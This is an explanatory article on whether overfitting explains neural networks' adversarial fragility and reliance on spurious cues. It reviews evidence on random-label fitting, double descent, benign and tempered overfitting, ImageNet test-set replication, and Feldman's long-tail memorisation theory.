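# Does overfitting explain adversarial examples and spurious correlations in neural networks?

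## The claim that neural networks memorise instead of learning

Neural networks are the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, including image recognition and chatbots. A training procedure adjusts a network step by step until its outputs match a large collection of examples. Critics say that a network trained this way memorises instead of learning, because it stores incidental details of its examples rather than the principle that connects them. They point to two failures. A change to an input too small for a person to notice can flip a network's answer, and networks often depend on cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

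Few researchers dispute that both failures happen. The dispute is over their cause. The usual suspect is overfitting, which in its strict sense means fitting the particular training sample, noise included, at the cost of accuracy on new data from the same source. (People also use the word more loosely.)

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The input passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer gives a score for every possible answer. The network computes f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the parameters.

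Training starts from a training set: n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the answers that the network ought to give. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output is from its label, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The parameters start out random. Back-propagation computes the gradient of L, which is how much the average loss would rise or fall if each parameter grew slightly. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes the image classifier that made the method famous in 2012, which had 60 million parameters and was trained on roughly a million labelled photographs in about a thousand categories. That is about sixty parameters per photograph, so it is easy to see why people suspected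 memorisation.

The average loss covers only the training examples. To find out how the network does on others, researchers hold back a test set that they don't use in training. The comparison relies on the assumption, stated by the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow (2018) in a lecture summary, that every training and test example comes independently from the same data distribution. A data distribution is an idealised source that gives a probability to each possible pair of input and label. For example, the source could be all the photographs that a certain camera at a certain lake might take, each labelled with the bird's name. If the assumption holds, the error on a large test set is a good estimate of the error on further data from that source, but not of the error on photographs from a different camera at a different lake.

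A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as the shape of a beak or the colour of the background. Several features may predict the label at once, and no finite training set can determine which of them a network should use, because countless functions give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on other inputs. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of those functions rather than another. Engineers build in some of this bias deliberately. Most image networks, for example, use convolution, an arrangement of the connections that, as Marcus explains, builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Gradient descent itself introduces other biases that nobody chose.

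### The panda and the waterbird

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that its true class stays the same, but the network's answer changes. The best-known one starts from a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. They then shifted each pixel value by 0.007, on the network's scale, in the direction that the gradient showed would increase the loss. This shift matches the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. Goodfellow reports in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the network classified the original as a panda with 60% confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with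 99% confidence.

Whether a network misclassifies an altered image depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which named adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them. Accuracy was still 51%. Changes about a sixteenth as large, computed to fool a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

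The bird classifier also makes mistakes on unaltered photographs. It is trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The background therefore predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does, and the classifier comes to rely on it. It tends to classify a duck in a wood as a landbird. The bird's shape is a core feature, which determines the label in any data for this task, while the background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label only in some data. Sergey Levine describes a medical counterpart in *Adversarial Examples*, a lecture for a Berkeley course. Hospitals use different machines and have different proportions of sick patients, so traces of the machine in an image help to predict the diagnosis.

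### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the critique has three premises and a verdict.

1. Networks can fit the noise in their training data, such as wrong labels and chance patterns, and in practice they do.
2. Fitting noise is the reason that tiny changes fool them.
3. Fitting noise is also the reason that they rely on accidental cues.

The verdict is that a high test score does not show that a network has learned a principle.

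In a simple picture that supports the second premise, each training image is a point and the network's decision is a boundary between pandas and gibbons. A network with more parameters than it needs can bend the boundary around every point, including mislabelled ones. Each bend leaves a small gibbon region close to ordinary pandas, so a small, well-chosen change to a panda image can move it into that region. Goodfellow (2017) drew this idea on a slide headed "Adversarial Examples from Overfitting", then sketched a rival explanation, "Excessive Linearity".

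The third premise needs more argument, because "accidental patterns" can mean two different things in ordinary speech. A mislabelled photograph is an accident of one training sample, and fitting it does not improve the score on a test set. Water behind ducks is a regularity of the source. It appears as often in the test photographs as in the training photographs, so a classifier that uses it scores well on both. Anyone who holds the third premise needs a reason to think that one mechanism accounts for both kinds of pattern.

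### Who has argued what

Hardly anyone has defended the whole argument in this form. Its parts come from people with rather different complaints.

The link between overfitting and fragility began as a guess. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find, which fits the picture of slivers well enough. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that researchers had first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularisation (restraints on how closely a network fits its data). Neither paper endorsed the guess. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples were "not just the results of overfitting", since many of their altered images also fooled networks with another design or another training set. Goodfellow and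 colleagues called the speculation unnecessary and proposed their own explanation.

They did accept something close to the verdict, and their paper did the most to spread it, although they had already dropped the second premise. Classifiers with excellent test scores, they wrote, "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts, because it works on naturally occurring data but fails on inputs that the data distribution rarely produces.

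Marcus has made a different argument since the 1990s. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he recalls a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy a number from input to output. The training numbers were all even and written in binary, so they all ended in 0. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd numbers, which end in 1. The training data contained no errors, and "the last digit is always 0" is an accurate rule for even numbers. Marcus concludes that networks are good at filling in between known examples and poor at going beyond them. He calls these interpolation and extrapolation, though statisticians also use "interpolation" to mean fitting every training label exactly.

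In his 2018 appraisal, Marcus collects similar cases from larger systems. A program that played the video game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. The mean accuracy of sixteen systems that answered questions about a passage of text fell from 75% to 36% after Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence. Marcus says the patterns behind such results are more superficial than they first appear. He does not think that networks merely store their examples. In *Breaking news*, he grants that current models "aren't literally look up tables" and can generalise to some degree, but not enough.

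Marcus has held that position through the mathematical results of 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that the method would carry over to other fields. The work relied on the proof checker Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. His objection is about whether a skill transfers to other fields and doesn't involve fitting noise.

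Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probabilistic reasoning, objects on other grounds. He described the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting" in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). He argues that the data being fitted contain only associations. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm, but an equation relating the two does not show which causes the other, and more data or a better fit would not change that. Even someone who has read a thousand barometers without error needs a causal model to know that pushing the needle down does not bring rain. Pearl also said he was "very impressed" that curve fitting had solved so many problems.

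François Chollet, who wrote the Keras programming library and co-founded the ARC Prize for progress on reasoning puzzles, often appears on lists of such critics. Marcus opens his appraisal with Chollet's remark from December 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Keumars Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his later charge that OpenAI set back progress towards human-like general intelligence by five to ten years. Both remarks concern where the field should focus. Chollet's theory of intelligence, which grades systems by how far they generalise, bears more directly on the claim that neural networks memorise instead of learning.

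Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2013 paper on adversarial examples and later a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests and then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and bring back the first when told about the second. He likened the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, in contrast to one who practises for 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to have the better career. He suspected that companies unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the tests. Sutskever was comparing models with people, who need far less data and are more reliable with what they know, and a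 network could fall short of that standard without having fitted any noise.

### What overfitting would predict

The causal claim in the second and third premises can be tested through its consequences. Levine draws several from what the lecture calls the overfitting hypothesis, and others follow from the definition. Four of these consequences matter most.

If overfitting is the cause, the networks that are easy to fool should have a wide generalisation gap, which is the error on new data from the training distribution minus the error on the training data. For the bird classifier, the relevant photographs are the rare ones, such as ducks on land. A classifier that gets these right in the training set but wrong in new photographs from the same source has probably memorised the training examples, whereas one that gets them wrong even in the training set has not memorised them.

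If overfitting caused these failures, they should also differ between networks and training samples, because noise differs from one sample to the next. Two networks with separate training sets should therefore bend their boundaries in different places, and an image altered to fool one should seldom fool the other. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two non-overlapping training sets of 30,000 images each. Likewise, if spurious features arose by chance, networks trained on different samples of bird photographs should learn different false cues.

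If overfitting causes the failure, remedies for overfitting should reduce it. More data reduces the influence of any one chance pattern. Regularisation limits how closely a network fits the details of its training data, for example by adding a penalty for large parameters. Early stopping ends training once the error on held-out data stops falling, before the network has fitted the oddest examples. Levine adds that simple models should not have the problem, because a linear classifier can only draw a straight boundary and so has little ability to fit stray points.

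Last, if fitting noise causes the failure, removing the noise should remove the failure. A network trained on correctly labelled data, with nothing random left to fit, should resist small changes and ignore false cues. Experimenters often find it easier to add wrong labels and measure whether the network gets worse. That can show that noise contributes to the failure, but to show that noise is the reason for it, they have to remove the noise and check whether any of the failure remains.

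## What overfitting means and how much of it networks do

People use "overfitting" for at least three things: a gap between training and test error, the exact fitting of wrong labels, and a research field's tuning of its methods to one public test set. A network can have a large gap even when all its training labels are correct, and researchers can tune their methods to a test set without ever training a network on it.

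### Three meanings and their tests

In its commonest use, the word means a large generalisation gap. Write L_S(h) for the share of the training sample S that a trained network h gets wrong, and L_D(h) for the probability that it gets a fresh example from the data distribution D wrong. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define the gap as

Δ = |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|

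In practice, researchers estimate L_D(h) with the test error. A classifier can have a small gap between training and test error and still be poor, for example if it misclassifies 40% of its training examples and 41% of new ones.

Overfitting can also mean interpolation, which is fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, so that the training error L_S(h) is zero. Suppose random label errors make even the best possible classifier disagree with a share q of the labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that an interpolating network then has a gap of at least q between its training error and its error on fresh labels, however much data it trains on, because the training error is zero and the error on fresh labels cannot fall below q. This part of the gap follows from the label errors alone and may do no harm. A network that had learned the true classes perfectly and also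 memorized the mislabelled training examples would have a gap of q and still give the best possible answer on every new example.

The third meaning applies to a community of researchers. If they try thousands of designs and keep whichever score best on the same public test set T, they may end up with designs that suit the accidents of T. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, call the difference between L_T(h) and L_D(h) the adaptivity gap. To look for it, someone has to collect a new test set from the same source. (When test questions leak into a language model's training data, the model itself has seen the test, which is a different problem.)

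### Networks can fit random labels

The best-known evidence that networks can memorise comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, 50,000 of them for training. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten and retrained the same networks, changing nothing else. With the usual regularisation switched off, the accuracies were as follows.

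| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks even fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, the much bigger collection that the 2012 classifier trained on, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without having its settings adjusted for the task.

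Random labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. The experiment therefore shows that these networks have enough capacity to memorize the entire training set. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can assign any labels to any n inputs of d numbers each. The first half of the critique's first premise, that networks can fit noise, is true.

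It does not follow that a network trained on true labels only memorises. A lookup table of the training photographs would have to guess on new ones and would get 10% right, whereas the small Inception network got 86%. All three networks in the table fitted the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies ranged from 52% to 86%, so a perfect fit reveals very little about what a network has picked up along the way. The difference must come from inductive bias, for instance from convolution. (Networks may still store some correctly labelled examples, especially rare ones.)

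Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing. A network can evidently learn from the remaining correct labels while memorising the random ones.

Regularisation mattered less than one would expect from textbooks. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The network generalised fairly well without either, and it could still fit random labels when the weight penalty was on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling error on new data.

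### From the U-shaped curve to double descent

These results were awkward for the standard theory of learning, which is based on the capacity of a class of models, or roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. The class of straight-line boundaries has low capacity, while the class of all polynomials, with no limit on degree, has infinite capacity. A theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971 guarantees a small generalisation gap for any data distribution if and only if the capacity is finite, and the guarantee is tighter for smaller capacity.

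Error on new data has two parts, and a model class's capacity affects both. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and it falls as the class grows. The estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than that best one, and it tends to rise as the class grows, because a richer class contains more models that fit the training sample by luck. The sum of the two forms a U when plotted against capacity. Statisticians traditionally looked for the bottom of the U and regarded a perfect fit to the training data as a sign of too much capacity.

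A network that can fit 50,000 random labels has so much capacity that the theorem gives no useful bound on its error on new data. That doesn't mean the network will generalize poorly. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the theorem covers the worst case over all distributions, and photographs of frogs and ships are not the worst case.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the U-shaped curve of test error to models with more capacity and found a pattern called double descent. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit every training label. Beyond the threshold the error fell again, sometimes below the bottom of the U.

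A linear model with n training examples and d features shows how this can happen. When d = n, there is generally one set of weights that fits all the labels, including their noise, and it often needs very large weights whose effects cancel on the training inputs but not on other inputs. When d is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, and those weights can be smaller when there are more features. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows the same curve in a linear model and in an image network as its layers are made wider.

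Researchers disagree about what the horizontal axis should measure. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several older methods, the second descent disappears and the curve becomes an ordinary U if one counts effective parameters, meaning those that affect the fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this criticism doesn't extend to deep networks. Either way, the number of parameters does not determine how much the boundary bends, so the simple picture of a boundary that bends around every point is incomplete.

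### What wrong labels cost

Double descent says little about how much harm the stored noise does. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens as the training set grows without limit. Let R_n be the expected error on new data after n training examples, R* the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, and K the number of classes, all equally common. For classification, the three kinds of overfitting are:

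- benign, if R_n approaches R*;
- tempered, if R_n approaches a value above R* but below 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing;
- catastrophic, if R_n approaches 1 − 1/K.

"Benign overfitting" is an odd name, since overfitting in the strict sense costs accuracy. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" for that reason.

The nearest-neighbour rule is the simplest tempered case. It stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored input. Its training error is zero, because the most similar stored input to a training example is the example itself. Suppose there are two classes, a random 10% of labels are flipped in both the training data and the new data, and the training set is so large that nearest neighbours nearly always share a true class. The rule then disagrees with a fresh label whenever exactly one of the two labels is flipped:

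0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

No rule can predict a random label flip, so an error rate of at least 10% is unavoidable. The other 8 points come from relying on a single stored label, and more data will not reduce them. A vote among the three nearest neighbours reduces the error to about 12%, but the rule then no longer fits its training data perfectly. If the number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the training set size, the error approaches the unavoidable 10%.

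Networks behave much like the nearest-neighbour rule. Mallinar and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 to telling animals from vehicles, flipped various shares of the training labels and trained a large convolutional network until it fitted them all. The test error grew with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. In their classification experiments, the error rose by roughly one percentage point for each extra percentage point of flipped labels, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule when the test labels are clean. Regression with exactly as many parameters as examples, which is the peak of the double-descent curve, overfits catastrophically.

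Early stopping changed the result. On photographs of house numbers, networks stopped at the best moment came close to zero test error as the data grew, even with a sizeable share of wrong labels. In a smaller experiment that tracked training step by step, the network first learned the true function, and test error came close to its minimum. The network then began to fit the noise, and test error rose while training error kept falling. This is overfitting in the strict sense, and early stopping, the textbook remedy, works on it.

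Many proofs of benign overfitting assume more input dimensions than training examples. Mallinar and colleagues held the dimension fixed and increased the number of examples, which they consider closer to practice, although their data sets were of moderate size. On their evidence, the second half of the first premise, that networks fit noise in practice, holds for networks trained to a perfect fit. Fitting noise makes these networks perform worse on new data, but the harm is limited and depends on how many labels are wrong.

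### Exact fitting with no wrong labels

Fitting the training data exactly can produce a poor predictor even when every label is correct. Ranade and Sahai (2026) show this in *The Fourth Quadrant* with a linear predictor and a single training example. Each input has one signal coordinate, which determines the label, and d nuisance coordinates, which are irrelevant to it. The signal coordinate has variance γ, called the signal strength, and each nuisance coordinate has variance 1. The training example x has signal coordinate √γ, nuisance coordinates whose squares add up to d, and label 1. On fresh examples, the label is the signal coordinate divided by √γ, and the nuisance coordinates are new random numbers.

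One step of gradient descent from zero produces the weights ηx, where η is the step size. The predictor multiplies each coordinate of an input by its weight and adds up the results. On the training example this gives η(γ + d), so the squared errors are

training error = (η(γ + d) − 1)²

test error = (ηγ − 1)² + η²d

The first term of the test error measures how far the response to the signal, ηγ, is from its correct value of 1. The second is the random variation that the nuisance weights add. Both errors equal 1 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

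When γ = 100 and d = 1,000, the step that fits the example exactly is η = 1/1,100. It gives a response to the signal of only 0.09 and a test error of 0.83, hardly better than always outputting zero. The step with the lowest test error is ten times larger, η = γ/(γ² + d) = 1/110. It gives a response of 0.91 and a test error of 0.09, but the output on the training example is then 10 instead of 1, a squared error of 81.

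The exact fit fails because the predictor's weights on the nuisance coordinates are copies of those coordinates in the training example. On that example, the coordinates are multiplied by their own copies and supply 1,000 of the 1,100 units in γ + d. When the predictor fits the right answer exactly, ten elevenths of its output therefore comes from accidental details. Those details don't recur in a fresh example, so only the remaining eleventh carries over. To respond to the signal at nearly full strength, the predictor has to overshoot the right answer on the training example.

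More data fixes this kind of memorising, but cleaner labels would not. The exact fit has a test error of 0.25 with ten such examples and 0.009 with a hundred. The result also depends on the predictor being linear. Ranade and Sahai describe a nonlinear way of combining examples that avoids the large training error.

The nuisance weights left over from training also make the predictor easy to fool. Suppose an adversary may change only the nuisance coordinates, which leaves the true label alone, by a root-mean-square amount ε per coordinate. Random changes mostly cancel out. An adversary who makes each change proportional to the weight on that coordinate gets them all to push the output the same way, and moves it by

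ε√d × (length of the nuisance weights) = εηd

The best step with ε = 0.1, a tenth of the natural variation in each coordinate, moves the output by 0.91, while a random change of the same size typically moves it by about 0.03. A test set samples the nuisance at random, so it reveals almost none of this sensitivity.

The exact fit's output changes by only 0.09 under the same attack. Ranade and Sahai note that this interpolating predictor is the less sensitive of the two, the opposite of what one would expect from the critique's second premise. This advantage means little, because all of the exact fit's outputs are ten times smaller. If the task were only to predict the label's sign, the two predictors would agree on every input and be equally easy to fool. The fragility in this model comes from learning a direction from few examples in many dimensions. For a given response to the signal, the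 smallest achievable sensitivity shrinks only as 1/√n with the number of examples n.

### Have researchers worn out their test sets?

By 2019 researchers had been competing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for nearly a decade, often choosing their settings by test score. Recht and colleagues built new test sets to check whether models had overfitted to the old ones. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. They then tested a wide range of published models, including some from before the rise of deep networks.

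Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Sampling error could account for only about one point.

The pattern across models does not look like overfitting to the test set. Later models came after more rounds of tuning, so if tuning had inflated the scores, these models should have lost the most accuracy on the new test, and gains on the old test should have shrunk or vanished on the new one. Instead, the models ranked nearly the same on both tests, and the better models lost less. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had found the same tendency in an earlier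 trial on CIFAR-10 alone. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

They attributed the drop to slightly harder images. For each candidate ImageNet photograph, they recorded the share of paid workers who agreed that it showed the given class. When they chose photographs whose shares matched those in the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they chose only the photographs with the highest agreement, it rose by 2.1 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in the matching. After they measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Test-set overfitting can therefore explain little of the drop on ImageNet. The results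 also mean that a modest change in how people choose photographs can affect accuracy more than years of work on the classifiers.

### Is any of this peculiar to deep learning?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, argues that it is not. Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

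Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and γ is a constant that sets how fast the penalty grows. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but given points on a straight line, it returns a straight line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the method favours simple answers among those that fit but rules nothing out. Wilson also reproduces the partly randomised CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than deep learning, and traces double descent back to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

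Wilson adds that an old kind of theorem already covers these cases. Choose a way of writing models down as strings of bits before looking at the data, and let K be the length of the shortest description of the trained model h. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The formula doesn't include the size of the class of models, so a network with millions of parameters gets a useful guarantee if it fits the data and compresses well. The formula also gives different guarantees for networks trained on real and random labels. A network that has fitted 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, which makes the square root larger than 1 and the guarantee worthless. For a network trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, Wilson cites a related bound that puts the error on new images below 16.6% with at least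 95% probability.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that preferring some models over others can explain good results from interpolation, but they object to calling this preference Occam's razor. The 1971 theorem concerns whole classes of models and assumes nothing about which models suit the world. They know of no comparable theorem connecting an individual model's simplicity to its error on new data. A model that is short in one coding scheme may be long in another, and the compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are short in the scheme chosen beforehand. Whether they are depends on the data, so appealing to simplicity assumes something about the world.

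The objection does not refute Wilson's narrower claim that the ability to fit noise does not set neural networks apart, since polynomials and Gaussian processes can also fit noise and still generalise. The bound is also valid for any coding scheme chosen in advance, but it does not explain why training on photographs should produce compressible networks. Wilson reports that larger networks tend to compress better after training than smaller ones, and describes the cause as an open question.

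## Memorising single examples and when it helps

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. With true labels, memorisation is harder to identify, because a network that classifies a training photograph correctly may have memorised that photograph's label or learned from the other photographs how to predict it. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) proposed a definition of memorisation that separates the two cases.

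### A score for memorisation

Take a training set S, a training procedure A and one example (xᵢ, yᵢ). Train the network many times on all of S, each time from different random starting parameters, and record how often it gets xᵢ right. Then take the example out and train again as many times. The memorisation score is the difference:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i]

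Suppose the example is a photograph of an overturned bobsled. If 95% of the networks trained on it recognise it as a bobsled, but only 15% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. An ordinary bobsled photograph might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because networks can learn to recognise it from the other photographs.

Averaged over the training set, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is the accuracy on unseen examples. Feldman shows that the average score therefore equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from the tiny effect of training on one example fewer. The three networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true CIFAR-10 labels had gaps of 14, 24 and 48 percentage points, so their average scores were about 0.14, 0.24 and 0.48. But a high score is not evidence of overfitting in the strict sense, because an example can have a high score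 whether or not memorising it makes the network worse on new data.

Memorisation in this sense also differs from verbatim recall, which means reproducing training data word for word or pixel for pixel. A classifier can memorise the label of a photograph without being able to reproduce the image. A language model may reproduce a famous poem that occurs thousands of times in its training text, but removing one copy would hardly change that, so that copy's memorisation score would be close to zero.

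### Why accuracy can depend on memorising

Feldman argues that fitting odd examples, which textbooks advise against, improves accuracy when the data have a long tail. A long tail consists of many rare kinds of example that together make up a considerable share of the data.

A class such as "bird" contains many subtypes, for instance different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subtypes are common and most are rare, so many appear only once in the training set. If one of these rare subtypes looks unlike the others, the learner cannot infer its label from the rest of the data. It has to memorise that one photograph or guess when the subtype appears again.

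Whether memorising a single example helps depends on how common its subtype really is. If the subtype makes up about 1/n of the data, knowing its label lowers the error on new data by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, the label is practically useless. The learner cannot tell these cases apart, because it has seen the subtype once in both. If it skips all such examples, it loses the useful ones too, and a long tail contains enough of those to raise the error noticeably.

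Feldman turns this into a bound. Let α be the frequency of a subtype, and let τ₁ be the average of α given that the subtype appeared exactly once in the training set:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

When all labels are correct,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

For example, take 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these gets nine tenths of them wrong and loses

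0.17n × 0.9 × 0.47/n ≈ 0.07

That is 7 percentage points on top of the 15% error that even the best learner would make.

The same reasoning applies to labelling errors. A learner cannot distinguish a mislabelled photograph of a rare subtype from a correctly labelled one, because in both cases the label does not follow from the other examples. As long as the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to fit it, which means memorising the errors along with the correct labels.

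The argument does not justify memorising every wrong label. When a common subtype has one mislabelled photograph, the many correct ones show what the label should be, and Feldman accepts that memorising the mislabelled one can do harm. Random label flips like those in Mallinar and colleagues' experiments affect common subtypes as well as rare ones, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy they cause. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorising errors may lower accuracy when the noise rate is high.

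The result also requires many subtypes with frequencies near 1/n. If every subtype were either common or extremely rare, ignoring the single examples would barely increase the error. The result further assumes that fitting one photograph improves the answers on others of its subtype. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers with many input dimensions and expects it to hold for deep networks. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of rare features.

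### A test on photographs

Measuring the score directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with thousands. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every example was in the training set of some networks but not others. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

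About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images, as one would expect from Feldman's argument. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average ones, even though some had wrong labels. Memorisation played a much smaller part on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

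If Feldman's explanation of why memorising helps is right, particular memorised images should help with particular test images of the same subtype. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image.

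They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. It fell from 72% to 45% on the 888 test images in the pairs, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

Part of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the images. When a training image raised the chance of success by more than 0.4, the pair was almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below 0.4, and most of those were similar-looking images from different series. The pairs are good evidence that memorising rare true cases raises accuracy, but they don't show that a network must also memorise errors. That claim still depends on the argument that a learner cannot tell rare true cases from errors.

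Differentially private training prevents a network from memorising individual labels by limiting how much any one example can affect it. Feldman cites results in which networks trained this way reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Without the restriction, the same networks reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Other studies found that accuracy falls more for groups that are rare in the data.

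### Shared patterns come first

A program that only stored its examples should learn them all equally easily. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained 100 networks from different random starts, each for a single pass through the data. Some real images were classified correctly by nearly every network, and others by almost none. When the inputs were random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. The networks were evidently using patterns that the easy examples shared.

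Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. So the networks learned the general patterns before the exceptions.

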